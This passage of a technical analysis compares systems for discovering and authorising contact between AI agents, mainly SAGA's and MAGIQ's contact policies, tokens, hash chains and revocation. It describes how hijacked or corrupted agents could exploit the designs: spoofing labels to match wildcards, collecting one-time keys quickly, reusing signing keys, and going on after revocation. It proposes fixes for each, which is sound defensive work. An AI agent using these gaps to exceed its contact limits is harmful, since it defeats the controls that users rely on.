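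The two approaches could work together. A public directory could list Bob's trade and his agent's identifier but leave out the endpoint, which a Provider would release under his contact policy. Carol could then find him without Mallory being able to collect endpoints in bulk. A2A similarly keeps restricted details in an extended card, but its public card already contains the endpoint.

### What is in use in late 2026

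| System | Check before giving out the address | Check at contact | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A | None by default; the operator can restrict the card | Receiving agent authenticates the caller | Version 1.0 in use |
| AGNTCY | Each registry's access rules | Left to the agents | Production service and public testbed |
| ANP | None on public descriptions | Receiving agent verifies identity and permission | Open specification |
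| Agent Name Service | Access control is a separate component | Access control is a separate component | Proof of concept |
| OpenAgenet | Whether the node may list the agent | Receiving agent verifies a signed request | Public pilot |
| Zhang and colleagues' architecture | Whether the listing is valid | Both agents present certificates | Prototype |
| SAGA and MAGIQ | Users' contact policies | Receiving agent checks the caller's credentials | Research prototypes |

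A2A has the broadest backing. Ghumare reports support from more than 150 organisations, though these do not necessarily run agents that strangers can reach. In August 2026 the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also houses the main protocol for connecting agents to tools. Jimenez and colleagues found in July 2026 that the most widely deployed pattern was to publish descriptions at known addresses, as A2A does with its cards. They considered AGNTCY's directory, which has a production service run by Cisco, the most complete federated one. It does not natively index A2A cards, so a company that publishes only a card will not appear in it.

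The newer systems have mostly shown that they can handle the load. Zhang and colleagues tried registration and discovery on Alibaba Cloud's agent platform, and in performance tests their prototype answered searches in 25 milliseconds on average. In Xu's tests of OpenAgenet, about 5,000 new listings reached every discovery node in 21 to 24 seconds on one computer. In an earlier test across three computers, 2,000 listings took about eight minutes. OpenAgenet's three example applications, which include online shopping, had passed offline checks but still needed live validation.

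Common standards are at an early stage. In October 2026, the IETF approved a working group on agent discovery, whose charter, *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), limits it to public information about agents. Identity management, methods for evaluating trust and searches across the wider internet are out of scope for now. The group will define the minimum information an agent should make public. The charter's examples include how to reach the agent, which SAGA and MAGIQ withhold until a user's policy allows contact.

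## How does a contact policy decide who may reach whom?

A contact policy in SAGA or MAGIQ is a list of rules that a user writes for one agent. Each rule has a pattern, which describes a set of agent identifiers, and a contact budget, the number of times each matching agent may obtain permission to make contact. An asterisk in a pattern stands for any text. For example, the rule (`*@company.com:email_agent`, 10) lets each agent at company.com with the label email_agent obtain permission up to ten times. Separate limits control how many messages an agent may send once it has permission.

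### The most specific rule decides

Several rules may match the same agent. The Provider then applies the most specific one and ignores the others. Suppose agent B wants to contact agent A. Let R be the set of rules in A's policy that match B's identifier, and let r* be the most specific rule in R. B's budget is:

Budget(A, B) = −1, if R is empty

Budget(A, B) = the budget in r*, otherwise

The value −1 means that no rule matches, so the Provider refuses contact. Syros and colleagues use −1 instead of 0 so that the user can distinguish an agent that no rule covers from one that has used up its budget. The first time B asks for contact, the Provider sets its counter for this pair of agents to B's budget.

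Syros and colleagues give a sample policy for a receiving agent called C. Suppose it belongs to Carol.

| Pattern | Budget |
|---|---|
| `alice@company.com:calendar_agent` | 15 |
| `*@company.com:calendar_agent` | 10 |
| `*@company.com:*` | 25 |
| `bob@mail.com:*` | 100 |

Alice's calendar agent matches the three company.com rules. The Provider applies only the most specific, which names the agent exactly and gives it a budget of 15 contacts. If Alice's colleague Dave has a calendar agent, it gets 10 contacts, and his email agent gets 25. Each of Bob's agents gets 100. An agent belonging to dave@mail.com matches no rule, so the Provider refuses it.

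A specific rule can therefore lower a budget as well as raise it. Carol's policy sets a generous budget for the company as a whole but a smaller one for its calendar agents.

That restriction is easy to avoid, because the pattern tests an agent's label and the agent's owner chooses the label. The Provider does not check that something called calendar_agent manages a calendar. If Dave registers his calendar agent as "planner", it gets 25 contacts instead of 10. The email address in an identifier is better evidence, because the Provider uses an outside service to check who the user is. Carol should therefore rely mainly on the email address when she decides whom to admit.

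Labels could also cause a more serious problem if the Provider lets an asterisk stand for any text. Suppose Mallory (mallory@mail.com) registers an agent with the label x@company.com:y. Its full identifier, mallory@mail.com:x@company.com:y, would match `*@company.com:*`, and Mallory would get the budget meant for company employees. Neither system's registration protocol specifies which characters a label may contain. The Provider can prevent the attack by banning @ signs and colons in labels, or by comparing the owner and the label separately.

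### Permission from one side or both

Because SAGA applies only the receiving agent's policy, an attacker who takes over Alice's agent can use it to contact any agent whose owner's policy allows contact from Alice's agent. To stop this, Alice has to deactivate her agent altogether.

In MAGIQ, each rule also has a direction. Avizheh and colleagues give two examples:

("receive", `*@company.com:email-agent`, 10)

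("send", `*@company.com:email-agent`, 20)

The "receive" rule lets each email agent at the company make contact up to 10 times. The "send" rule lets the user's own agent contact each of them up to 20 times. For Alice's agent to reach Bob's, Alice needs a send rule that matches Bob's agent, and Bob needs a receive rule that matches hers. The Provider finds the most specific rule on each side and starts the counter at the smaller budget:

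Starting counter = min(Alice's send budget, Bob's receive budget)

Suppose Alice allows 20 contacts and Bob allows 10. The counter starts at 10, so the Provider refuses the eleventh request even though Alice would have allowed it. If Bob had allowed 30, Alice's limit of 20 would have applied.

If Alice has no matching send rule, her budget is −1. The smaller of −1 and 10 is −1, so the Provider refuses. The Provider also refuses if Alice allows 20 contacts but Bob has no matching receive rule.

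| Alice's send budget | Bob's receive budget | Contacts in SAGA | Contacts in MAGIQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| No rule | 10 | 10 | None |
| 20 | No rule | None | None |

The second row in MAGIQ's appendix on contact policies contains a misprint. The formula for the smaller budget lists the receiving agent's budget twice and omits the initiating agent's. If Alice allowed 5 contacts and Bob allowed 10, code that copied this formula would give Alice's agent 10. A test with budgets of 20 for Alice and 10 for Bob would not reveal the error, because Bob's budget is the smaller one anyway. The formal definition later in the paper includes both users' budgets, which is clearly what Avizheh and colleagues intended.

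Permission in one direction does not imply permission in the other. Bob's agent can reply within a session that Alice's agent has opened, but it needs a send rule from Bob and a receive rule from Alice to open one itself.

Send rules mainly protect Alice and the people her agent might bother. If she allows contact only with agents at company.com, an attacker who hijacks her agent cannot use it to approach strangers, even those whose policies admit everyone. But send rules do little to protect Bob from a malicious owner such as Mallory, who can write a send rule that covers every agent and sets a budget of a million. Bob still depends on his receive rules.

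Send rules also require Alice to predict which agents her agent will need to contact. If it finds a cheaper supplier halfway through a task, it cannot contact that supplier until she adds a rule. She could let her agent contact anyone, but she would then lose most of the protection that MAGIQ adds.

### When no rule is the most specific

In Carol's policy, it is clear which company.com rule is the most specific because the patterns are nested. Alice's calendar agent is one of the company's calendar agents, which are among the company's agents.

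Patterns can also overlap without one group containing the other. Suppose Bob writes these two rules:

(`alice@company.com:*`, 40)

(`*@company.com:calendar_agent`, 5)

Alice's calendar agent matches both rules. The 40-contact rule is more specific about the owner, and the 5-contact rule is more specific about the label. Syros and colleagues select the rule with the "highest specificity" but do not define specificity or explain how to settle a tie. MAGIQ uses the same wording. The README file for SAGA's code shows how to enter rules but does not cover ties either.

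Two natural ways to measure specificity give different limits for Alice's calendar agent. If the Provider gives priority to the owner, the agent gets 40 contacts. If it counts characters other than asterisks, the owner pattern has 18 and the label pattern has 27, so the agent gets only 5. Counting characters also makes the result depend on the length of people's names. If Bob wrote the same 40-contact rule for bartholomew.smith@company.com, that pattern would have 30 characters and would take priority over the label pattern.

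Ties matter most when a user tries to block somebody. Suppose Bob decides to block Alice and changes her budget from 40 to −1, the value that blocks an agent in SAGA. If the Provider counts characters, the label pattern still takes precedence, and Alice's calendar agent can still make contact five times. Bob would have no reason to suspect this, because his policy has a rule that appears to block all of Alice's agents.

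Kuma, a tool that controls traffic between software services, documents how it handles ties. When two policies are equally specific, it applies the more recent one. In its documentation's example, one policy allows service b to reach service a, and a later one allows service c to do so. The later policy overrides the earlier one, so the documentation advises users to combine the two if they want both to apply. This rule makes the outcome predictable, but it could undo a block in Bob's case, because if he blocked Alice in March and updated the calendar rule in April, her calendar agent would regain access.

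It would be safer to apply the smallest budget among the tied rules. A block is a budget of −1, lower than any other, so it would win every tie. Bob could still make exceptions, such as blocking the whole company but admitting Alice's calendar agent by its exact name, because the more specific rule would not tie with the block. MAGIQ already takes the smaller budget when two users disagree, so it would be natural to do the same when one user's rules conflict.

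### How much contact a wildcard allows

The Provider counts contacts separately for each pair of agents, so n agents covered by a rule with a budget of b can together make up to n × b contacts.

Suppose company.com has 200 employees, each with one calendar agent and one email agent. Under Carol's policy, Alice's calendar agent can make 15 contacts. The other 199 calendar agents can make 10 each, or 1,990, and the 200 email agents can make 25 each, or 5,000. Carol has therefore allowed up to 7,005 contacts from one company, although the largest budget she wrote for it was 25. The total rises whenever the company hires somebody or an employee registers another agent, without Carol's approval.

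Carol's main protection is the choice of which agents to admit, because a budget limits only how often each one can contact hers. If a single message is enough to hijack her agent, each of the 400 agents at company.com has at least ten chances to deliver it. Syros and colleagues argue that budgets stop malicious messages from spreading widely from agent to agent, but a budget matters more against attacks that need repeated contact than against those that need one message.

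SAGA also limits the total number of new contacts, because each one uses up a one-time key that Bob has uploaded. When the keys run out, the Provider refuses every agent until Bob uploads more, even if the individual budgets would allow more contacts.

In the README's sample registration, the user supplies 10 one-time keys and a single rule, with the pattern `*` and a budget of 10 contacts per agent. Syros and colleagues put SAGA's capacity at about 270 million agents in their NDSS 2026 slides, with the registry divided among seven groups of machines. If the system were full, the rule alone would allow about 2.7 billion contacts, but the keys limit the total to 10.

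In the same example, one agent could use all 10 keys and leave none for anyone else. A larger supply helps only partly. Suppose Bob uploads 100 keys and allows each agent at company.com 25 contacts. Four agents can use all the keys without exceeding their budgets. The Provider will then refuse Alice's agent, even if it has a budget of 15 and has never contacted Bob's agent. The limited supply protects Bob from a flood of contacts, but it also allows a few agents to block the others.

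Bob can upload more keys at any time, and his software could do so automatically. But each refill would allow more contacts, so unlimited automatic refills would remove the cap. He could limit refills to a fixed number of keys per day, although a few agents could still take each day's supply. To protect Alice's access, the Provider would have to reserve some keys for her agent or set a total for each rule. SAGA's rules cannot express, for instance, a policy that allows everyone at the company a shared total of 100 contacts and keeps another 15 for Alice.

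MAGIQ does not use one-time keys, so it does not have this limit. Its detailed protocol sets a maximum number of sessions separately for each pair of agents, so nothing in the contact policy caps the total number of contacts that Bob's agent may receive. The overview describes this maximum as the number of sessions that an agent can "initiate, or respond to", which could mean an overall cap.

When one agent coordinates several others on a task, MAGIQ sets a total budget for the messages that the coordinating agent sends. This helps Alice control what her own agent does during the task, but it does not limit how many other people's agents can contact Bob's.

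### Blocking an agent and changing a budget

Users can change their policies through the Provider at any time. To block an agent in SAGA, a user adds a rule that matches the agent and has a budget of −1. The Provider checks the policy before the counter, so a block takes effect even if the agent has contacts left. The block only prevents new permissions and does not cancel any access token the agent already holds.

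Syros and colleagues also suggest revoking access by removing a rule. This works if no other rule matches the agent, but it would fail in their own sample policy. Suppose Carol wants to exclude Alice's calendar agent, so she deletes the rule that gives it a budget of 15 contacts. The rule for all the company's calendar agents then applies, and Alice's agent gets a budget of 10. If Carol deletes that rule too, the company-wide rule applies, and the budget rises to 25, which is more than the agent had originally.

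Carol needs to make two changes to block all of Alice's agents. She should set the budget for `alice@company.com:calendar_agent` to −1, because the existing rule for that exact name would otherwise take precedence over a broader block. She should also add `alice@company.com:*` with a budget of −1, which covers Alice's other agents and any she registers later. If Carol blocked only the calendar agent, Alice could register a second one under a new label and use the company's budget of 25.

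A user can also deactivate an agent, which stops all incoming contact. SAGA lets users deactivate only their own agents, so that nobody can remove someone else's from the system. The disadvantage is that Carol can block Mallory's agent only for herself. If Mallory's agent contacts a thousand people, each has to notice the abuse and block it separately.

Changing a budget raises another difficulty. The Provider sets the counter when two agents first make contact, and neither SAGA nor MAGIQ specifies what should happen to it when the user later changes the budget. Suppose Bob has allowed Alice's agent 15 contacts and it has used 12, which leaves 3. Bob now lowers the budget to 10. The Provider could do one of the following:

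| What the Provider does | Contacts left | Total contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the old counter | 3 | 15 |
| Restarts the counter at 10 | 10 | 22 |
| Subtracts the 12 past contacts from 10 | None | 12 |

If the Provider restarts the counter, Bob's attempt to reduce contact allows seven more contacts than leaving the policy alone would have. Subtracting past contacts is best if Bob wants a lower lifetime limit. But he needs the Provider to restart the counter if he is renewing an expired budget to allow ten more contacts. The software should therefore ask him whether he is setting a new total or adding contacts.

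Each budget limits the total number of contacts, with no time period, so users would have to renew budgets fairly often. If Alice's agent contacts Bob's once a week to arrange a meeting, a budget of 15 lasts 15 weeks. Bob could renew a larger budget less often, but an attacker who took over Alice's agent could use all of it in one day. A weekly allowance would suit regular contacts better, and the Provider could enforce it with a clock and the counters it already keeps.

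### Can people write these policies?

SAGA's command-line program prompts the user to "Enter contact rulebook". The README's sample answer is `[{"pattern":"*", "budget":10}]`. Users have to get the brackets and quotation marks right, and those who copy the sample admit every agent in the system. A finished product could offer a form instead, but users would still have to understand which rule takes priority and what happens when they delete one.

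Users can make a bad decision even with a well-designed form. In SAGA's threat model, attackers trick users into adding a malicious agent to their contact policies. The Provider then applies the policy correctly and allows the malicious agent to make contact.

The experiments on the two systems show that software can enforce a policy quickly, but not that users can write one that does what they want. Syros and colleagues ran their agents with prepared user configurations and synthetic data, and Avizheh and colleagues state that their work involved no human data collection. A simple test would be to show people Carol's policy and ask how many contacts Alice's agent would get if Carol deleted the first rule.

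Researchers working on other kinds of agent permission have tried to reduce the amount that users must specify. Zhou and Zhang describe several approaches in their survey:

- One system predicts which data a person would let an agent access, based on their sharing preferences in different contexts.
- Janus first applies the user's standing rules. It passes any action that these do not approve to an assistant, which can ask the user.
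- Another approach lets people write reusable rules about the consequences of an action, with "allow", "ask" and "deny" as the possible answers.
- Conseca derives restrictions on an agent from the context of its task, using only information that the designers have marked as trusted.

Syros and colleagues also mention *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that software translate a user's plain-language instructions into structured permissions for review. Bob would then not have to write the brackets and quotation marks himself. The review would help only if he could recognise a mistake, such as a misplaced asterisk.

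These approaches mostly concern what a user's own agent may do with data and tools, so their success would not show that software can predict whom Bob wants to hear from. Prediction would probably work best for people he already knows, since his address book and past meetings provide evidence. It would be much harder for strangers, where Bob most needs help deciding, because the Provider has little more than an identifier when a new agent asks for contact.

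Asking Bob would be safer in such cases, but SAGA and MAGIQ only let the Provider grant or refuse a request for contact. To consult Bob, the Provider would have to hold the request until he answered, which could take hours. Bob's closest alternative under the present rules is to give strangers a budget of 1, so that each new agent can make contact once and he can then decide whether to allow more.

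## How is a permission carried, spent and withdrawn?

When the Provider allows contact, Alice's agent still has to prove this to Bob's agent, which took no part in the decision. Bob's agent must also be able to tell when the permission has run out. SAGA does both with an access token that Alice's agent attaches to every request. MAGIQ uses the Provider's signature as proof of permission, and each message then uses up one of a fixed series of secret values.

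### How SAGA turns a one-time key into a token

The Provider stores Bob's public one-time keys, each with his signature, and Bob's agent keeps the matching private ones. Alice's agent has a single long-term pair, its access control key. Once the Provider has given Alice's agent one of Bob's public one-time keys, the two agents follow these steps:

1. They open a TLS connection and check each other's certificates.
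2. Alice's agent sends the one-time key, its own details (including its public access control key) and the Provider's confirmation that it is registered.
3. Bob's agent checks Alice's certificate, the confirmation and the one-time key.
4. Each agent combines its own private key with the other's public key, using the Diffie–Hellman method. It passes the result through a key derivation function, which turns it into an encryption key.
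5. Bob's agent creates a token, encrypts it under this shared key, stores it and sends it to Alice's agent.

If a is the private access control key of Alice's agent and s is Bob's private one-time key, the shared key is:

K = KDF(gᵃˢ mod p)

In the earlier example with p = 23 and g = 5, the private keys 4 and 3 gave the shared value 18. Suppose 4 is the long-term private key of Alice's agent, whose public key is also 4, and 3 is the private value of Bob's first one-time key. If his next one-time key has the private value 7, its public value is 17. Alice's agent computes 17⁴ mod 23, Bob's agent computes 4⁷ mod 23, and both get 8. Each one-time key therefore produces a new shared key, although Alice's agent uses the same long-term key. SAGA's software does the equivalent calculation on an elliptic curve, which gives strong security with much shorter keys.

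If Mallory intercepts the encrypted token, she cannot read it, because she has neither private key.

The token itself is:

token = Enc_K(N, T_issued, T_expire, Q_max, PAC)

N is a random number that makes each token different. The two times are when Bob's agent issued the token and when it expires, Q_max is the maximum number of requests, and PAC is the public access control key of Alice's agent.

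On every request, Bob's agent checks that it issued the token to the requesting agent, that the token has not expired, and that the token has requests left. The token contains only the limit, so Bob's agent has to count the requests used. If the connection drops, the agents can open a new one and continue with the same token.

Both agents are supposed to discard the token when they consider the task complete. Syros and colleagues give a sample conversation in which the initiating agent sends five messages to arrange a 30-minute meeting. With a limit of 10, it would have five requests left. Instead of discarding the token, a corrupted agent could keep the conversation open and use the remaining requests to ask for something else.

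### How much a corrupted agent can send

Suppose Bob's policy gives Alice's calendar agent 15 one-time keys, and his agent allows 10 requests per token. Alice's agent can make at most:

15 × 10 = 150 requests

After that, Bob has to renew the permission. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) lists uploading new one-time keys and resetting the counter as separate actions that users can take through the Provider to do this. Bob may need to do both.

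Syros and colleagues have the Provider give out only one key at a time, so that an attacker who takes over Alice's agent finds as few unused keys as possible. However, the attacker can request more. The protocol is meant to run again only when a token has expired or reached its limit, but the Provider cannot check this because it does not see the token. With a round trip of 150 milliseconds, a corrupted agent could collect all 15 keys in little more than two seconds.

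A minimum wait between keys would slow an attacker. If the Provider gave Alice's agent at most one key per hour, an attacker would need 14 hours to collect all 15, and Alice or Bob might notice in the meantime. The wait would also delay honest agents that occasionally need two tokens in quick succession.

### Counting messages with a hash chain

In SAGA, only Bob sets the request limit, and Alice cannot limit how many messages her own agent sends. In MAGIQ, both users set a message budget for each session, and each agent can verify the other's budget. The method comes from a 1996 design by the cryptographers Ronald Rivest and Adi Shamir for very small online payments, in which a customer paid by revealing one secret value after another.

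Suppose Alice allows her agent to send three messages to Bob's agent in a session. Her agent starts from a secret value s₀, called the seed, and applies a hash function H three times:

s₁ = H(s₀, 1, session, Bob's agent)

s₂ = H(s₁, 2, session, Bob's agent)

s₃ = H(s₂, 3, session, Bob's agent)

Alice's software signs the end value s₃ together with the number 3. Her agent then reveals the values in reverse order.

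| Message | Alice's agent reveals | Bob's agent checks | Messages left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s₃ and s₂ | Alice's signature on s₃ and 3, and that s₂ hashes to s₃ | 2 |
| 2 | s₁ | That s₁ hashes to s₂ | 1 |
| 3 | s₀ | That s₀ hashes to s₁ | 0 |

To send a fourth message, Alice's agent would need a value that hashes to s₀, which is infeasible to find. Bob's agent also keeps a counter, which has reached zero. Alice's software signs only once for the whole chain, and every later message takes a single hash to check.

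When Bob's agent has seen s₂, it can recognise s₁ but should not be able to work it out in advance.

The protocol as printed has a flaw that lets Bob's agent build the whole chain before Alice's agent has revealed any of it. The seed is computed from the session number, the names of the two agents and an index, and Bob's agent recomputes it as a final check, so it has everything it needs to generate the chain. Alice's agent still could not exceed its budget, but a revealed value would no longer show that Alice's agent sent the message, since Bob's agent could have produced it. Avizheh and colleagues elsewhere describe the seed as random, and the kind of function they use normally takes a secret key, which the formula leaves out. Adding a secret key would make the values unpredictable again, but Bob's agent would then need the key to carry out the final check.

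The agents can also detect changes to the text of a message. During the handshake, they exchange random numbers and hash them together to get a session key. They use this key to compute a tag for every later message, and the tag no longer matches if somebody on the network alters the message. Each message also repeats the last chain value the other agent sent, which fixes the message's place in the conversation.

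### Why each link names the session and the other agent

If the links were plain hashes, with s₃ = H(s₂) and so on, an attacker who controlled Alice's agent could get her signature on s₃ and show the same chain to both Bob's agent and Carol's. Each would receive a valid signature and a chain that nobody had used with it before. The attacker could then send six messages despite Alice's limit of three, or three hundred by contacting a hundred agents.

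Each link includes the name of Bob's agent, so the chain doesn't work with Carol's agent, which puts its own name into the calculation, gets a value other than s₃, and rejects the message. Each link also includes the session number, so Alice's agent can't reuse the chain with Bob's agent the next day. The receiving agent can use the position in the chain (1, 2 or 3) to track how much of the budget has been used.

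The links have to carry this information because Alice's signature covers only the end value and the length. The session number must also be new each time, but the opening message, as printed, does not include one. A programmer would have to decide how the two agents agree on a number and make sure Bob's agent never accepts an old one.

### The smaller budget ends the session

Bob's agent builds a second chain for its replies, and Bob's software signs the end value. Each request uses one value from Alice's chain, and each reply uses one from Bob's. The effective limit is therefore:

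Q = min(Alice's message budget, Bob's message budget)

If Alice allows three messages and Bob allows five, Alice's agent runs out after three requests. With the limits reversed, Bob's agent stops after three replies.

This holds even if an attacker controls one of the agents, because the honest one checks both chains. If the attacker controls both, neither agent enforces the limit. This matters little, since they can communicate outside MAGIQ anyway.

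Each user also sets a time limit. When both agents are honest, the shorter limit applies, but a corrupted agent can ignore its own. If Alice allows 10 minutes and Bob allows 30, an attacker who controls Alice's agent can keep the session going for 30. Bob's agent enforces his limit by checking a clock, so the time limit depends on accurate clocks, whereas the message limit depends on cryptography.

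Counting this way requires more from users' software than SAGA does. Bob can sign SAGA's one-time keys in advance and then keep his signing key offline. In MAGIQ, both users' software has to sign a chain at the start of every session, so both signing keys must be available whenever the agents talk. Avizheh and colleagues assume that trusted hardware protects this software. The software also has to compare each request with the user's limits, because a corrupted agent could otherwise get it to sign a chain of a thousand values.

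### Sharing one budget among several agents

Suppose Alice's agent is arranging a dinner with Bob, Carol and Dave, and Alice wants it to send no more than 40 messages in total. A single chain of 40 values would not work well, because if Alice's agent had already used some of them with Bob's agent, Carol's agent would have to learn about those messages to check how many values were left.

MAGIQ instead divides the budget into several chains. Alice's agent makes four chains of 10, for example two for Bob's agent and one each for Carol's and Dave's. Alice's software could sign the four end values separately, but it saves time by combining them in a Merkle tree, which summarises many values in one hash. If E₁ to E₄ are the end values, the tree is:

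left = H(H(E₁), H(E₂))

right = H(H(E₃), H(E₄))

root = H(left, right)

Alice's software signs the root and the chain length, 10. Suppose E₃ belongs to Carol's chain. To open a session with Carol's agent, Alice's agent sends E₃, the signed root and two other hashes, H(E₄) and left. Carol's agent hashes E₃, combines that hash with H(E₄) to get right, combines left with right, and checks that the result equals the root. This proves that Alice's signature covers the chain. Even a tree of 1,024 chains would need only ten extra hashes.

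Each chain works with only one agent, so Carol's agent does not need to track what Alice's agent has sent to Bob or Dave. The four chains together contain 40 messages.

However, the method is rigid. Alice's agent has to decide whom to contact before it starts. If Bob's agent settles everything in two messages, Alice's agent cannot transfer the other 18 to Dave's.

Avizheh and colleagues therefore describe a second version for agents that choose their contacts as they go. Alice's software creates a set of one-time signing keys, builds the tree from their public halves, signs the root and gives the private halves to her agent. For each new contact, the agent makes a chain and signs its end value with an unused key. With four keys and chains of 10, the total should again be 40.

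But the limit now depends on Alice's agent using each key only once. A corrupted agent could use the same key to sign one chain for Bob's agent and another for Carol's, and so on for as many agents as the contact policies allowed. Each signature would pass verification, and no receiving agent would have a record of the other chains. Avizheh and colleagues assume that secure record-keeping prevents the reuse of keys, which is a strong assumption in a system designed to withstand corrupted agents. Preventing reuse would require either keeping the keys in hardware that the agent cannot override or giving the receiving agents a shared record of used keys. The version with a fixed list of contacts avoids this weakness, so it is the better choice when the total matters.

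### How long can an agent continue after Bob removes it?

Suppose Bob removes Alice's agent from his contact policy at noon, while it still has a token.

The SAGA paper gives two accounts of whether a user can cancel a token that an agent already holds. In the security analysis, Syros and colleagues say that a token stops working when it expires, when it reaches its request limit, or when the user removes the agent from the contact list. But none of the three checks that Bob's agent makes on each request involves the contact list or the Provider. Later in the paper, in a test of an attacker with a valid token, blocking the attacker only prevents it from getting new one-time keys. The protocol as specified matches this second account.

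If Bob's agent issues a 24-hour token for 10 requests just before noon, Alice's agent can make those requests at any time until just before noon the next day. In their conference slides, Syros and colleagues consider token lifetimes from one minute to 24 hours, so Alice's agent could have much less time to use a token.

Unused one-time keys are a bigger problem, because they never expire and Bob's agent accepts them without checking his contact policy. An agent that collected its 15 keys before noon could still exchange them for tokens afterwards.

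| What Alice's agent holds at noon | Requests it can still make | Time it can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | None |
| One new 24-hour token | 10 | Up to 24 hours |
| 15 unused one-time keys | 150 | No fixed limit |

If Alice's agent used the 15 keys one after another, each with a 24-hour token, it could remain in contact for 15 days. It could also save some of the keys for months, until Bob's agent deleted the matching private keys.

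MAGIQ has a similar gap. An open session continues until a budget runs out or Alice's agent ends it, and the protocol has no step for Bob to end it early. The Provider's signature has no expiry date, so Alice's agent could save it and open a session after Bob had removed the agent from his policy. Bob could stop this more easily than in SAGA, because his software must sign a chain of replies before each session. It could check his current contact policy first and refuse to sign. The protocol does not specify this check, but it would be easy to add.

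### What would close the gap?

Bob can solve most of the problem without the Provider. When he blocks Alice's agent, his software could tell his own agent at the same time. His agent would delete the tokens it had issued to Alice's agent and refuse any further one-time key exchange with it. This would take effect on the next request and add no network delay. SAGA's receiving agents already store the tokens they issue, so the change would be small.

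It is harder to help when Alice discovers that an attacker has taken over her agent. She can deactivate it at the Provider, but Bob's agent does not find out. There are several ways to tell it:

- Bob's agent could ask the Provider about every request. This would close the gap almost completely, but it would add a round trip each time and make every conversation depend on the Provider, which both designs try to avoid.
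- The Provider could notify the agents that Alice's agent has permission to contact. It knows which ones these are, because it gave out the keys. An attacker who controlled the network could block the notice, though, and Bob's agent would not know that it had missed one.
- Alice's agent could attach a statement from the Provider, signed within the past five minutes, that it is still active. If Alice deactivated it, the Provider would stop issuing statements and Bob's agent would refuse it within five minutes.

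The last option is probably the best compromise. Blocking the network would not help the attacker, since Bob's agent would refuse any request without a recent statement. An agent in a long conversation would need to contact the Provider every five minutes instead of at every request. But an outage at the Provider would also end existing conversations within five minutes, whereas SAGA's agents can currently continue until their tokens run out.

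All three depend on the Provider carrying out the withdrawal. Laws and colleagues point out that a dishonest Provider could discard Bob's or Alice's instruction and send back a false confirmation. They propose an audit in which a user registers an agent, revokes it and then tries to reach it. If the attempt succeeds, the Provider has not revoked the agent. The auditor would have to try without an existing token, because an old token could still pass SAGA's listed checks even if the Provider had done everything correctly.

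### The price of checking more often

Smaller limits reduce what an attacker can do with one permission, but they send honest agents back to the Provider more often. Both teams estimate the resulting delay with the same formula. If an agent makes m requests and each permission covers Q of them:

Total delay = (round trip to the Provider + cryptography) × ⌈m / Q⌉

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up, since an agent that needs two and a half permissions has to get three.

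For MAGIQ, Avizheh and colleagues put the cryptography at 20.33 milliseconds per session. With a round trip of 150 milliseconds and 100 requests, the delays are:

| Requests per permission | Permissions needed | Total delay | Average per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 17.0 s | 170 ms |
| 5 | 20 | 3.4 s | 34 ms |
| 10 | 10 | 1.7 s | 17 ms |
| 50 | 2 | 0.34 s | 3.4 ms |
| 100 | 1 | 0.17 s | 1.7 ms |

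Raising the limit from 1 to 10 requests per permission saves about 153 milliseconds per request. Raising it from 10 to 100 saves only another 15 milliseconds and lets an attacker make ten times as many requests with each permission.

Short conversations gain even less from a high limit. If Alice's agent needs five requests to arrange a meeting, it has to obtain only one permission whether the limit is 5 or 100 requests. Bob could set the limit a little above what a typical task needs with almost no loss of speed.

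The formula somewhat underestimates the delay because it includes only one round trip. An agent without an open connection to the Provider has to set one up first, which takes further round trips. With a distant Provider, these could add more delay than all the cryptography.

### What the teams measured

Avizheh and colleagues compared the two systems on the tasks from the SAGA paper, with a limit of 10 requests. They used published measurements of network delays for an initiating agent in Europe, a receiving agent in Asia and a Provider in the western United States. They measured the cryptography on a 16-core workstation, so it would probably take longer on the laptops and phones that SAGA is meant for.

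| Cost | SAGA | MAGIQ |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation delay per task | 0.165 s | 0.176 s |
| Opening a user account (user's side) | 2.3 ms | 36.2 s |
| Opening a user account (Provider's side) | 194 ms | 0.26 ms |
| Registering an agent (user's side) | 15 ms | 36.0 s |
| Registering an agent (Provider's side) | 213 ms | 5.4 ms |
| Handling a request for contact (Provider's side) | 1.46 ms | 2.96 ms |
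| Data to open a session | 2.12 KB | 88.65 KB |
| Data per request | 0.59 KB | 0.56 KB |

The 11-millisecond difference per task is too small for a user to notice. Most of the delay in both systems comes from the round trip to the Provider, so moving the Provider closer would save more time than choosing SAGA's faster cryptography.

Running the language model takes far longer than authorisation in either system. In the original SAGA tests, Syros and colleagues found that authorisation took less than 0.6% of a task's total time. The share rises as models get faster. Avizheh's team describes MAGIQ's delay as well under 2% of the total in tests with newer models, but the team's own figures give slightly more than 2% for the two quickest tasks. One of these, the calendar task with Qwen-3.5, took 8.6 seconds in total.

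When one agent worked with two others in turn, MAGIQ's delay nearly doubled, to 0.336 seconds, because the agent had to open two sessions, as the formula predicts. Authorisation would take about two and a half seconds for an agent that contacted 15 others in turn.

MAGIQ's main recurring overhead is data. Opening a session takes about 42 times as much data as in SAGA, mostly because quantum-resistant certificates and signatures are large. The ratio falls to about 12 over a session with 10 requests, which uses about 94 KB in MAGIQ and 8 KB in SAGA. Either amount is trivial on a home connection. But with a limit of one request per session, 100 requests would use about 9 MB in MAGIQ, compared with 0.3 MB in SAGA, which gives MAGIQ's users another reason to avoid very small limits.

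The 36-second registrations come from computing the tree of keys for MAGIQ's signature scheme, XMSS, in which each key can sign only once. With the standard settings used in the tests, a tree holds 65,536 keys, or about 180 signatures a day for a year, which should be plenty for Alice. But MAGIQ's Provider also puts a hash-based signature on every permission to make contact, and a busy service could use up a tree of that size within minutes. A large Provider would need a scheme that allows many more signatures, and its performance figures might differ from those reported.

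The time limit on each permission also determines how many agents a Provider can serve. In their slides, Syros and colleagues report that SAGA can handle roughly 100,000 to 200,000 key operations a minute. This fits their estimate of 270 million agents if each agent contacts the Provider once a day, which works out to 187,500 requests a minute. At that rate, the same machines could serve only about 187,500 agents if each had to renew a one-minute token continuously, or about 11 million if tokens lasted an hour.

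## What would it mean for contact authorisation to be secure?

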